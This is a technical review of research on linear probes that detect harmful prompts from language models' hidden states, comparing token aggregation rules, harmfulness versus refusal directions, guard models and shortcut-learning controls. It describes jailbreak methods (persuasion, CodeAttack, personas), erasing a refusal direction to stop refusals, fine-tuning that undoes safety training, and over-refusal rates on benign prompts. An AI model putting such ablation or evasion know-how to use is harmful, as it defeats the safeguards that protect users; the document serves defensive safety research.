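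The choice of rule may hardly matter for single sentences. Hazenoot and colleagues obtained their best result on environmental sentences with the last token, and their best results on social and governance sentences with the maximum in each dimension, but the differences are small. On governance, Llama-3.1-8B reached an accuracy of 0.864 with the maximum and 0.860 with the rule that had done best on validation data. The 95% interval around the lower figure is ±0.016, so the result does not show that governance needs a different rule from environmental topics.

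### Complete replies and replies in progress

A long harmful answer, unlike a short request, can contain evidence of harm in nearly every sentence, which suits averaging. *When Do Model Internals Help?* tested probes on Qwen2.5-32B's own replies, and the mean beat the last token, but only by 0.010 AUROC.

Results differed more between the rules once thresholds were set. For complete replies, the thresholds were chosen to target a 1% false-positive rate on separate calibration data. Replies were also scored as the model wrote them, with an alarm raised the first time a score passed the threshold.

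| Rule | Harmful complete replies caught | False positives, complete replies | Harmful replies caught during writing | Safe replies with any alarm during writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 89.6% | 3.9% | 90.8% | 8.1% |
| Last token | 73.7% | 2.5% | 61.8% | 14.5% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 92.8% | 6.8% | 91.3% | 1.7% |
| Learned attention | 85.5% | 3.9% | 82.4% | 4.7% |

On complete replies, every rule exceeded the intended 1% false-positive rate. The mean and learned attention both reached 3.9%, so they can be compared directly, and the mean caught more harmful replies. The last token caught the fewest harmful replies but also produced the fewest false positives, so its lower catch rate partly reflects a stricter threshold.

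During writing, the last token was worse on both counts than every other rule, probably because its score depends on whichever word the model has just written. The experiment set each threshold using the highest score that each safe calibration reply reached. A score that jumps around will sometimes be high even in a safe reply, which raises the threshold and makes the probe miss harmful replies. Averaging smooths out these jumps. If the scores at 16 positions varied independently, their average would have a quarter of the standard deviation of a single score, but neighbouring scores are not independent, so the real reduction is smaller.

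If the last-token probe is trained on complete replies, its fitted direction may also not work partway through a reply, when the last token may be in the middle of a sentence. The rolling mean gave the best balance while replies were being written, and raised its first alarm after a median of 14% of the reply, compared with 29% for the mean. These medians cover only the replies that each probe caught, and an early alarm may still come after the harmful content.

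### Learning the weights of tokens and layers

Learned attention could in principle avoid the choice between the last token and the mean, but its results vary. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, it had the highest average AUROC on development data, above 0.95, but softmax weighting did slightly better on the test sets. On Qwen2.5-32B's complete replies, learned attention had the lowest AUROC of the four rules.

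The amount and source of the training data may explain part of this. McKenzie and colleagues found that the mean worked best with few examples, while attention and softmax weighting needed more data to perform best. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours*, attention was slightly ahead of the mean on familiar high-stakes messages (0.996 against 0.993) but behind it on conversations from a new source. The extra flexibility can help a probe find the relevant tokens, but it can also lead the probe to fit patterns specific to the training texts.

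Other detectors learn how to weight layers. Hazenoot and colleagues trained a linear classifier at almost every layer and combined the classifiers' scores with logistic regression. In HERALD's experiments, changing the token helped more than adding layers. Switching from the mean to the last token raised F1 by 2.2 points, while using all layers instead of the best single one raised it by 0.8. With last-token states from Llama-3.1-8B, the final layer alone gave an F1 of 84.7, the best single layer gave 85.5, and all layers together gave 86.3. A recurrent network that learned how to combine the layer scores reached 85.7, slightly below HERALD's seven hand-designed features.

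## Interventions: harmfulness and refusal are read at different tokens

In several chat models, the hidden state at the last instruction token mostly reflects whether a prompt is harmful, while the state at the final prompt token mostly reflects whether the model is about to refuse. Models usually refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, so a probe's accuracy on ordinary test sets can't show whether it detects harm or refusal. Researchers separate the two by finding harmless prompts that the model refuses and harmful ones that it answers, and by changing hidden states to see how the reply changes.

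### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model they found a direction v, scaled to length one, that controls refusal. Erasing it replaces each hidden state h with

h′ = h − (h·v)v

and the model then stops refusing harmful requests. Adding a multiple of v instead makes the model refuse harmless ones.

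The direction v comes from the difference between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts at a template token after the user's message. The two sets of prompts differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses them, so v could represent either. If v represented harmfulness, erasing it might stop refusals because the model would no longer represent the request as harmful.

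### Four groups of prompts

Zhao and colleagues set out to separate these possibilities after noticing that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the user's message are missing. The last instruction token can already attend to the whole request, so the template tokens must contribute something other than the request's content.

They sorted plain instructions, with no jailbreak wording, into four groups according to whether the instruction was harmful and whether the model refused it. The two groups in which the model behaved as intended served as reference clusters. They then measured which cluster each remaining prompt was closer to, for example by the difference

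d = cos(h, refused harmful cluster) − cos(h, accepted harmless cluster)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A positive d puts a prompt nearer to the refused harmful cluster.

| Prompt | Model's reply | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the final prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Complies | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless | Refuses | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

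Hidden states at the last instruction token therefore cluster by whether the prompt is harmful, while those at the final prompt token cluster by the model's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues also checked the other template tokens after the message and the words just before its end. Only at the last instruction token did both kinds of prompt cluster by harmfulness in all the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models they tested. Reading the hidden state one token earlier or later can change what a probe detects.

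Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that clustering alone leaves another explanation open. The final prompt token might also represent harmfulness, but wrongly for these prompts, and that error might cause the wrong reply. Ruling this out requires an intervention.

### Asking the model whether a prompt is harmful

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and a refusal direction from the final prompt token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them is about 0.1. But adding either direction to the hidden states of harmless requests makes the model refuse, so ordinary steering doesn't distinguish them.

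Their solution was to change the question so that recognising harm and producing a refusal word call for opposite answers. The input describes what the user wants, asks whether the prompt could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the outcomes with a cake and a bomb:

| Request | Answer without steering | Change to the hidden states | Answer with steering |
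|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | No | Add refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Add refusal direction | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction normally makes the model refuse, but here it makes the model answer "Certainly", so the direction must do more than promote refusal words.

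The second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because "No" is both the correct answer about the cake and a typical refusal word. The refusal direction could have made the cake seem harmful, which favours "Certainly", while pushing the model more strongly towards "No". The bomb request is more informative. If the refusal direction mainly represented harmfulness, adding it should have reinforced "Certainly", but the model answered "No", in effect calling the request harmless. This fits a direction that promotes refusal words whatever they mean in context, though it may still carry some information about harm.

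A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to help. The researchers replied that the refusal rate in this experiment is the rate of "No" answers. They expect that without the instruction to choose between two words, the model would sometimes decline to answer and sometimes give something like "No".

The harmfulness direction also varies more between kinds of harm than the refusal direction does. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an analysis of the open model Olmo 3 7B during training, found that the directions for subcategories of harm share some structure but don't converge to a single direction. A single harmfulness direction is therefore an average over the harms in the training set used to find it.

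### Latent Guard

If a model can comply with a harmful request while its hidden state still clusters with those of other harmful requests, that state can be used to detect harmful prompts the model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard on this idea. It classifies a prompt by the harmfulness cluster its hidden state falls into. They tested it on harmful prompts that had avoided refusal through added suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates, and on the two groups of plain prompts that the model handled wrongly. On persuasion prompts with Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

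Latent Guard also kept working after Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the underlying models to accept harmful instructions, because the harmfulness signal hardly changed. Cao and colleagues' probes similarly kept working after harmless fine-tuning.

The ranking reversed in Llorente-Saguer's comparison of guard models on plain prompts, where Latent Guard (AUROC 0.959, TPR 0.576 at 1% FPR) did clearly worse than Llama Guard 3. The results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Zhao and colleagues used only harmful prompts that the chat model had failed to refuse, so accuracy is the share of them that the detector flags at its current threshold. Llorente-Saguer measured the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, with benign prompts that include the alarming-sounding ones from XSTest. Latent Guard may therefore be a useful second check on persuasive prompts but not a good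 replacement for a guard model on all traffic.

### Directions from the final token and from the maximum

Llorente-Saguer's geometric experiments compare a different pair of readouts, the final prompt token and the maximum of each hidden-state dimension over the tokens of the same templated prompt. The directions fitted to these readouts are on average about 73° apart, and 75° apart at the layer chosen for the final token. The 73° angle is unrelated to the 73° rotation between Gemma-3's base and chat versions, which was measured between two models using a single aggregation rule.

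To test whether the maximum depends on the final token's direction w, Llorente-Saguer removed w from every vector, using the same formula that erases v, and fitted a new direction under each rule. The table gives AUROC before and after the removal, all at the layer chosen for the final token.

| Chat model | Angle between directions | Final prompt token | Maximum, chat template | Maximum, raw prompt |
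|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 85° | 0.991 → 0.719 | 0.929 → 0.949 | 0.968 → 0.969 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 72° | 0.988 → 0.802 | 0.990 → 0.991 | 0.982 → 0.982 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79° | 0.999 → 0.601 | 0.996 → 0.997 | 0.981 → 0.982 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 63° | 0.994 → 0.729 | 0.996 → 0.997 | 0.991 → 0.981 |

Removing w was bound to weaken the final-token probe, because w is the difference of means at that token. The exact size of the loss is also uncertain, since Llorente-Saguer reports 0.813 for Llama and 0.788 for Gemma in another experiment that apparently used the same procedure.

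The AUROC of the maximum barely changes. Even the original direction, without refitting, loses at most 0.004 on templated prompts, so the maximum can evidently separate the classes without w.

The two directions still have something in common. Llorente-Saguer reports that removing w leaves 89% to 98% of the length of the maximum's difference-of-means vector, and concludes that w accounts for at most 11% of it. But if the vector makes an angle θ with w, the remaining length is sin θ times the original and the removed component's length is cos θ times the original. A remaining length of 89% therefore corresponds to an angle of about 63° and a removed component nearly half as long as the whole vector. The maximum keeps its accuracy because the rest of the vector is enough to separate the prompts.

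These results also do not show that the model has two separate features. Suppose it has a single harm feature, which adds (1, −1) to the hidden states of harmful words and the closing marker in a harmful prompt. All other tokens, including those in harmless prompts, have the state (0, 0). The final token's direction is then (1, −1). Taking the maximum of each entry over the words of a harmful prompt gives (1, 0), because other words have a 0 where the harmful word has −1. The two directions are therefore 45° apart. Removing the final token's direction turns (1, −1) into (0, 0), which makes detection at that token impossible, but it turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), which a probe can still distinguish from (0, 0).

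One feature can therefore produce both the large angle and the asymmetric effect of removing w. Two separate features could too, and Llorente-Saguer leaves the question open. The experiments do show that a fitted direction is specific to a particular readout. They don't include the causal tests that Arditi and colleagues ran. Llorente-Saguer calls w the refusal direction because it is calculated the same way as theirs, but chose its layer by how well it separates prompts, not by its effect on refusals.

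### Why a token that signals refusal detects plain harmful prompts so well

The final prompt token outperformed the other readouts in Llorente-Saguer's template comparison, even though it mainly signals refusal. On clean prompts, refusal is a good proxy for harm because a chat model usually refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones. If a model refused 98% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones, a detector that reported only whether the model will refuse would have a TPR of 98% at an FPR of 1%, without any separate information about harm.

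The same detector would do much worse where refusal is unreliable. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B complied with 65.5% of harmful requests that had been rewritten persuasively and refused 10.9% of XSTest's prompts. A perfect refusal detector would therefore catch at most about 35% of the persuasive requests and, if all the XSTest prompts were harmless, raise false alarms on about 11% of them.

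The final prompt token may contain information about harm as well as refusal, but a probe trained on clean prompts can separate them with little use of the harm information. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 otherwise, and another is 3 if the model will refuse and 0 otherwise. When the model refuses exactly the harmful prompts, the difference of means is (1, 3). A probe with these weights gives a refused harmful prompt a score of 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, a refused harmless prompt 9, and an accepted harmful prompt 1. It separates the training prompts perfectly but ranks the refused harmless prompt far above the accepted harmful one.

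Harm and refusal come apart on four kinds of input in particular:

- plain harmful requests that the model happens to accept;
- wrapped requests, which final-token probes can miss for this reason;
- harmful requests to a model that someone has fine-tuned or edited to stop refusing;
- hard benign prompts that the model refuses.

Adding such examples, labelled by harmfulness, to the training set should make a final-token probe rely less on refusal. In the example above, a probe with weights (1, 0) would classify all of them correctly.

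### How information about harm leads to refusal

Different directions for harm and refusal don't imply that the two are independent. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, traced a connection between them by measuring what each attention step and each feed-forward step adds to the residual stream. They used 18 base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and the chat models built on them. For harm, they fitted linear probes to each step's output. For refusal, they converted the residual stream into scores z for possible next tokens and calculated

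R = log Σ exp(z) over refusal tokens − log Σ exp(z) over compliance tokens

before and after each step. A step contributes to refusal if it raises R more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

Probes on attention outputs had a higher average AUROC than probes on feed-forward outputs in all 36 models, with the widest gap in the early layers. Chat training did not systematically improve either kind of probe, but it increased the feed-forward steps' net contribution to refusal in all 18 pairs of models. The median share of their positive contributions that came from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. When Weng and colleagues altered early attention outputs, R shifted at the end of the network. Resetting the later feed-forward outputs to their original values removed much of this shift, which suggests that these steps turn information from attention into refusal.

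*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar arrangement in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. At every layer, the change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal had a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction. Harmful and harmless prompts separated most at layer 9, whereas the length of the refusal change grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. The separation by harm was only 0.95 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.75 under the normal model used earlier.

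Models seem to differ in what information their refusals depend on. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) took 42 matched pairs of requests to OLMo-3-7B and swapped parts of the hidden states between the two requests in each pair. The swapped parts lay along a set of directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. Adding directions to the set increased the effect on the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction achieved. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals depended on broader moral content, and the result for Qwen2.5-7B was unclear.

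Reblitz-Richardson also found that the hidden states just before the reply vary in few directions. A common measure of this is the participation ratio,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. It equals k if the variance is spread evenly over k directions. At the closing template token it was 8.6 to 14.7 in four models, compared with more than 33 at content tokens in the three non-reasoning models. Two random directions in a 15-dimensional space have a typical cosine of about 1/√15 = 0.26, against 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. At this token, then, a moderate overlap between two directions may be an accident, which is a good reason to rely on interventions more than on angles.

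### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, so the final prompt token no longer comes right before the answer. Weng and colleagues examined six such models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families at six positions: the start of the assistant's turn, the start of the reasoning, three points within it, and the position just before the answer.

Probes could detect harmfulness at every position, but their AUROC fell during the reasoning and recovered just before the answer, possibly because the states in between mostly represent details of the task. The feed-forward steps contributed little to the refusal measure R during the reasoning, then a median of 16.76 just before the answer. With reasoning switched off, the median just before the answer was 13.94.

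This doesn't prove that the model decides only at the end. R counts words that would begin a refusal or an agreement, which are unlikely to come next in the middle of a chain of reasoning. It would miss a decision stored in some other form. Still, Reblitz-Richardson found that the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, could change whether it refused, in either direction. For models that reason before answering, the final prompt token is probably a less reliable guide to refusal than the position just before the answer.

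### Training the two directions together

Chua and colleagues' method, HARC, tries to close the gap that lets a model comply with a request it represents as harmful. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and the refusal direction from a closing template token are most similar around layer 12 of 32 and diverge in the late layers. HARC fine-tunes the model at the layers where they are well separated. Let p_harm be the cosine between the last instruction token's state and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine between the template token's state and the refusal direction. The losses are

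harmful prompt: max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

harmless prompt: max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

where m is a margin. Training thus pushes both cosines above m for harmful prompts and below zero for harmless ones. HARC applies the same losses to the average state over the first 32 tokens of the reply, using directions fitted there. Nothing in these formulas makes refusal depend on harmfulness directly; the two simply learn to respond to the same prompts.

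The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Attack success is the average over four jailbreak methods, including CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task.

| Model | Version | Attack success | CodeAttack success | XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
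| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

HARC reduced successful attacks and made the model refuse fewer XSTest prompts, whereas ordinary fine-tuning made it refuse more. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two directions, because HARC also penalises changes to the model's replies to harmless prompts. Training on only the prompt or only the reply reduced successful attacks about as much as training on both, but led to more refusals on XSTest.

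CodeAttack remained the hardest case because its prompts activate neither direction, which leaves HARC little to strengthen. In another attack, prompts that give the model a rebellious persona activated the harmfulness direction but not the refusal direction, as Zhao and colleagues' account would predict. In a third, prompts reworded by an automated attacker activated only the refusal direction, yet the model still complied. A probe on the last instruction token would probably miss these reworded prompts, and a high refusal score at the end of the prompt does not guarantee that the model will refuse.

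Anyone who can change the model's weights can also easily undo HARC's protection. Fine-tuning on roughly 160 harmful examples was enough to break it.

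## Control experiments: does the probe read harm or wording?

A probe can use any difference between two sets of prompts to tell them apart. If all the harmful prompts are questions and all the harmless ones are commands, a probe that detects questions will score perfectly without detecting harm. Control experiments test for such shortcuts by changing a prompt's wording but not its harmfulness, or the other way round. They suggest that shortcuts account for much of the near-perfect accuracy on standard test sets, but they don't suggest that hidden states lack information about harm.

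### Probes on unfamiliar sources

Wang and colleagues trained support vector machines on the last token's hidden state at the last layer of seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe to separate Alpaca prompts from prompts in one harmful collection, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models, in percent, on held-out prompts from the training collections and on three new collections.

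| Harmful training set | Familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100 | 79.2–87.6 | 10.5–30.5 | 12.1–43.4 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4 | 89.0–95.2 | 0.0–7.5 | 0.4–15.2 |

Larger models did not improve detection. Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval detected 29% of HarmBench prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and 13% on Llama-3.1-70B.

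Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned superficial patterns instead of harm, but these figures alone don't establish that. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the share of prompts flagged at the threshold set in training. A shift in scores could lower that share even if the probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones just as well.

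Sadhu and colleagues found such shifts in their audit of compliance detectors, when they fitted a probe on one area of regulation and applied it to another. Average AUROC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943, but a threshold set for 5% false alarms in the original area produced a false alarm rate of 26% or more in the worst 5% of transfers.

The Dolly column helps to separate the two explanations, because it gives the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Suppose a probe flags a share f of the harmless prompts and a share t of the harmful ones. As the threshold loosens, neither share can fall, so

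t(1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t)

The Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on BeaverTailsEval flagged 14% of Dolly's harmless prompts and 29% of HarmBench's harmful ones, so its AUROC on that pair lies between 0.25 and 0.90. Across all 28 combinations of model, training set and harmful test set, the upper limit ranges from 0.83 to 0.95. The ranking against Dolly was therefore imperfect in every combination, so a shifted threshold can't fully explain the results, but the ranking could still have been fairly good in many cases. At the threshold used, half of the combinations flagged a larger share of Dolly's prompts than of the harmful ones.

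Sentence form may explain part of the failure. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist mainly of instructions. A probe that classified questions as harmful and instructions as harmless would do very well on the training collections but miss most of AdvBench and HarmBench.

### Word-count baselines

To find out whether separating the familiar collections requires a language model at all, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on counts of single words or short word sequences. For single words, the classifier computes

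s = log(P(harmful) / P(benign)) + Σ n_w log(p_w / q_w)

where n_w is the number of times word w occurs in the prompt, and p_w and q_w are its frequencies in the harmful and benign training prompts. If "bomb" makes up 0.2% of the words in harmful prompts and 0.01% in benign ones, each occurrence adds log 20, or about 3.0, to the score. Word order has no effect.

The word-count classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, and most exceeded 95%. A probe's high accuracy on such data therefore doesn't show whether it detects harm or vocabulary, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy with different information. Comparing probes and word-count classifiers on new sources would be more informative, but Wang and colleagues report word-count results only for familiar sources.

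Sadhu and colleagues made both comparisons on seven safety datasets. Their probe was a difference of means on the last token of Llama-3.2-1B. In the held-out test, they fitted one direction to ten other datasets, some of them about compliance, and applied it to the one left out. The table gives AUROC.

| Dataset | Word counts, same source | Probe, same source | Word counts, held out | Probe, held out |
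|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.903 | 0.884 | 0.674 | 0.706 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.895 | 0.903 | 0.777 | 0.740 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.850 | 0.893 | 0.725 | 0.708 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.836 | 0.809 | 0.661 | 0.694 |
| WildGuard | 0.826 | 0.918 | 0.623 | 0.718 |
| Aegis 1.0 | 0.811 | 0.752 | 0.685 | 0.639 |
| BeaverTails | 0.766 | 0.782 | 0.703 | 0.820 |

On average, the probe leads only slightly, by 0.849 to 0.841 on the same source and by 0.718 to 0.693 on held-out data. Across all eleven datasets in the held-out test, including four on compliance and professional advice, both methods averaged 0.728. With Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's average rose to about 0.76.

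The probe and word counts are equally accurate on average, but their scores differ widely on some test sets. On held-out compliance cases, the probe scored 0.783 and word counts scored 0.523, which is close to chance. On a set of legal questions, the probe scored 0.549 and word counts scored 0.865. These differences show that the two methods rely on partly different information.

### Harmless rewrites of harmful prompts

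Wang and colleagues' most direct test removes the harm from a harmful prompt but keeps its form. They had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words without changing the grammar or length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful prompts should classify these rewrites as harmless. Across four collections of harmful prompts and three models, they did so for only 8% to 37% of the rewrites.

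GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions, changing their sentence structure but not their meaning. The table shows accuracy, in percent, for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless class.

| Model | Source | Original data | Harmful words replaced | Replaced and rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
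| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

This is strong evidence that the probes depended on form, because rephrasing left the content harmless but reversed most of the verdicts. The result isn't specific to support vector machines, since logistic regression and a small neural network also passed only about 23% to 30% of the word-replaced prompts on Gemma-3-4B.

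The experiment still has two weaknesses. GPT-4o was told to substitute harmless words that look or sound like the originals, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. A language model might process some of these odd phrases as misspelt harmful requests. The experiment also lacks a fourth group, harmful prompts rephrased in the same way as the harmless ones. If the probes flagged those, they would be detecting content as well as form.

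If a probe reads wording instead of harm, the training data may be more responsible than the hidden states. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 1 for harmful content and 0 otherwise, and another is 2 for the sentence form typical of AdvBench and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that every harmful training prompt has that form, giving (1, 2), and every harmless one has a different form, giving (0, 0). Both the difference of means and the support vector machine then give the direction (1, 2), with a threshold of 2.5 halfway between the two classes.

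| Prompt | Hidden state | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, AdvBench form | (1, 2) | 5 | harmful |
| Harmless, AdvBench form | (0, 2) | 4 | harmful |
| Harmful, other form | (1, 0) | 1 | harmless |
| Harmless, other form | (0, 0) | 0 | harmless |

This probe makes the errors that Wang and colleagues found, although the first entry on its own identifies harmful content perfectly. As with refusal, adding the two middle groups to the training set would fix these errors. Unless the training set includes harmless text in the same form as the harmful text, a probe can't show whether the model represents harm separately from form.

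Wang and colleagues find that three chat models are 96.5% to 100% accurate when asked to classify prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench as harmful or harmless. They conclude that the limitation lies in probing, not in the models' understanding. But these original collections also differ in wording, so the test doesn't show that the models would judge the harmless rewrites correctly. Asking the question also changes what the model needs to compute at the last token.

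In a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states, the harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites fell into the same cluster. The plot keeps only the two directions with the most variation. Those directions could mostly reflect sentence form, and a probe could still detect harmfulness along a third.

The probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which Wang and colleagues attribute to alarming words such as "kill". Sentence form is another possible cause, because most XSTest prompts are questions. Testing the probes on XSTest's matching unsafe prompts would help separate the two explanations.

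### Closing punctuation

Wang and colleagues repeated their test at the first, middle and last layers. At the first layer, the last token's hidden state already separated BeaverTailsEval from Alpaca with 94% to 98% accuracy. The hidden state at that layer mostly reflects the token itself, so this accuracy may come largely from differences in how the two datasets' prompts end.

The closing full stops of AdvBench are an extreme case. Llorente-Saguer counts a final punctuation mark in every AdvBench prompt and in 0.1% of Alpaca prompts. For a yes-or-no feature that is present in a share t of harmful prompts and a share f of harmless ones,

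AUROC = (1 + t − f) / 2

which here comes to 0.9995. A detector that checks only for a final punctuation mark would therefore beat every probe in Llorente-Saguer's main results on this pair of collections. He counts no closing punctuation in HarmBench, so the same detector would miss all of it.

XSTest also has none by the same count, which is surprising for a set with so many questions. Copies of a dataset can differ, so researchers should check the endings in the files they use.

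This problem affects a probe on the last token of raw text most, because that token is the full stop. Averaging over a 15-token prompt reduces the full stop's weight to one fifteenth, but a linear probe can still pick it up. A chat template puts a fixed marker at the end, but the marker can attend to the full stop, so templates don't remove the problem.

Stripping the punctuation, as Llorente-Saguer does, removes the most obvious shortcut but leaves others, such as whether a prompt starts with a verb or a question word.

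### Why another study found good transfer

Llorente-Saguer's probes, trained on AdvBench, had an average AUROC of at least 0.961 on HarmBench and JailbreakBench. These experiments differ in almost every respect from those of Wang and colleagues, whose results they seem to contradict.

| | Wang and colleagues | Llorente-Saguer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful training prompts | BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions | AdvBench |
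| Harmless training prompts | Alpaca | Alpaca |
| New harmful prompts | HarmBench, AdvBench | HarmBench, JailbreakBench |
| Harmless test prompts | Dolly | Alpaca, XSTest |
| Closing punctuation | No removal mentioned | Removed |
| Layer | Last | Best on validation data |
| Classifier | Support vector machine | Direction optimised for ranking |
| Aggregation rule | Last token | Maximum in each dimension |
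| Metric | Accuracy at the trained threshold | AUROC |
| Models | Chat, 4B–72B | Base, chat and refusal removed, 0.5B–1.3B |

Some of these differences probably matter little. Wang and colleagues' probes caught only 23% to 46% of AdvBench whether they used the first, middle or last layer. Chat training made no consistent difference either, with the base version doing better in two of three models. The aggregation rule is also an unlikely cause, because last-token probes on raw prompts had an AUROC of 0.972 in Llorente-Saguer's comparison.

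The metric explains more of the difference between the two results, because Llorente-Saguer's AUROC of 0.961 on HarmBench corresponds to a catch rate of only 60% at 1% false alarms. The harmless test set also matters. Wang and colleagues' probes made almost no errors on Alpaca, so with Alpaca as the harmless class, their AUROC could be close to 1 even with a very low catch rate on HarmBench. But 60% is still twice Wang and colleagues' best result on HarmBench. The most likely remaining cause is the training data, because AdvBench resembles HarmBench much more than a collection of questions does.

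### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tests that explanation on a larger scale, with 18 collections and 105,000 prompts. They include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a password, and harmless text. In each round, a logistic regression trains on all the collections except one and then classifies the one left out. (Two closely related collections count as one, which makes 17 rounds.)

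The table compares this with ordinary cross-validation, in which every collection contributes to both the training and test data. It gives AUROC.

| Model | Ordinary cross-validation | One collection left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The right-hand column combines scores from 17 separately trained probes, and one probe's scores may run higher than another's. Part of the drop could therefore come from these differences rather than from poor ranking within a collection. The best threshold for a single collection ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Within the six collections that contain both harmful and harmless prompts, AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

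When Fomin left the harmful-request collections AdvBench and HarmBench out of training one at a time, accuracy on the two combined was 71%. When Fomin left both out, it fell to 45%. Training on either collection evidently helps a probe recognise the other, so Llorente-Saguer's transfer from AdvBench to HarmBench is a comparatively easy test.

The choice of token also changed the results. Fomin's main probe uses the marker that ends the user's turn. For some of the held-out collections, the table compares the accuracy obtained with this marker and with the final prompt token, in percent at a threshold of 0.5.

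| Collection left out | End-of-turn marker | Final prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful) | 90.8 | 97.7 |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 42.8 | 65.0 |
| LLMail (instructions planted in emails) | 71.4 | 29.1 |
| Dolly (harmless) | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| All 17, weighted by size | 81.8 | 78.9 |

The probe on the final prompt token detected 50% more HarmBench prompts, and its average accuracy on the five harmless collections was slightly higher, so a looser threshold doesn't explain the gain. The token's link to refusal may explain it. Chat models usually refuse plain harmful requests, but an instruction hidden in an email may not trigger a refusal.

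The probe still misses many plain requests when the threshold is set more carefully. When Fomin allowed 3% false alarms on harmless collections, the end-of-turn probe caught 64% of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts combined. Llama Guard 3 caught 97% at the same false-alarm rate. The probe did better than Llama Guard 3 on jailbreaks and planted instructions.

One reason probes do much worse on unfamiliar collections is that they can learn to recognise the collection instead of the harm. From the last-layer hidden state, a linear classifier identified which of the 18 collections a prompt came from 89% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Eleven of the 17 test collections are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising one of these collections is enough to know the label. This isn't the only reason, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five collections containing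 both harmful and harmless prompts when the probe had not trained on the collection.

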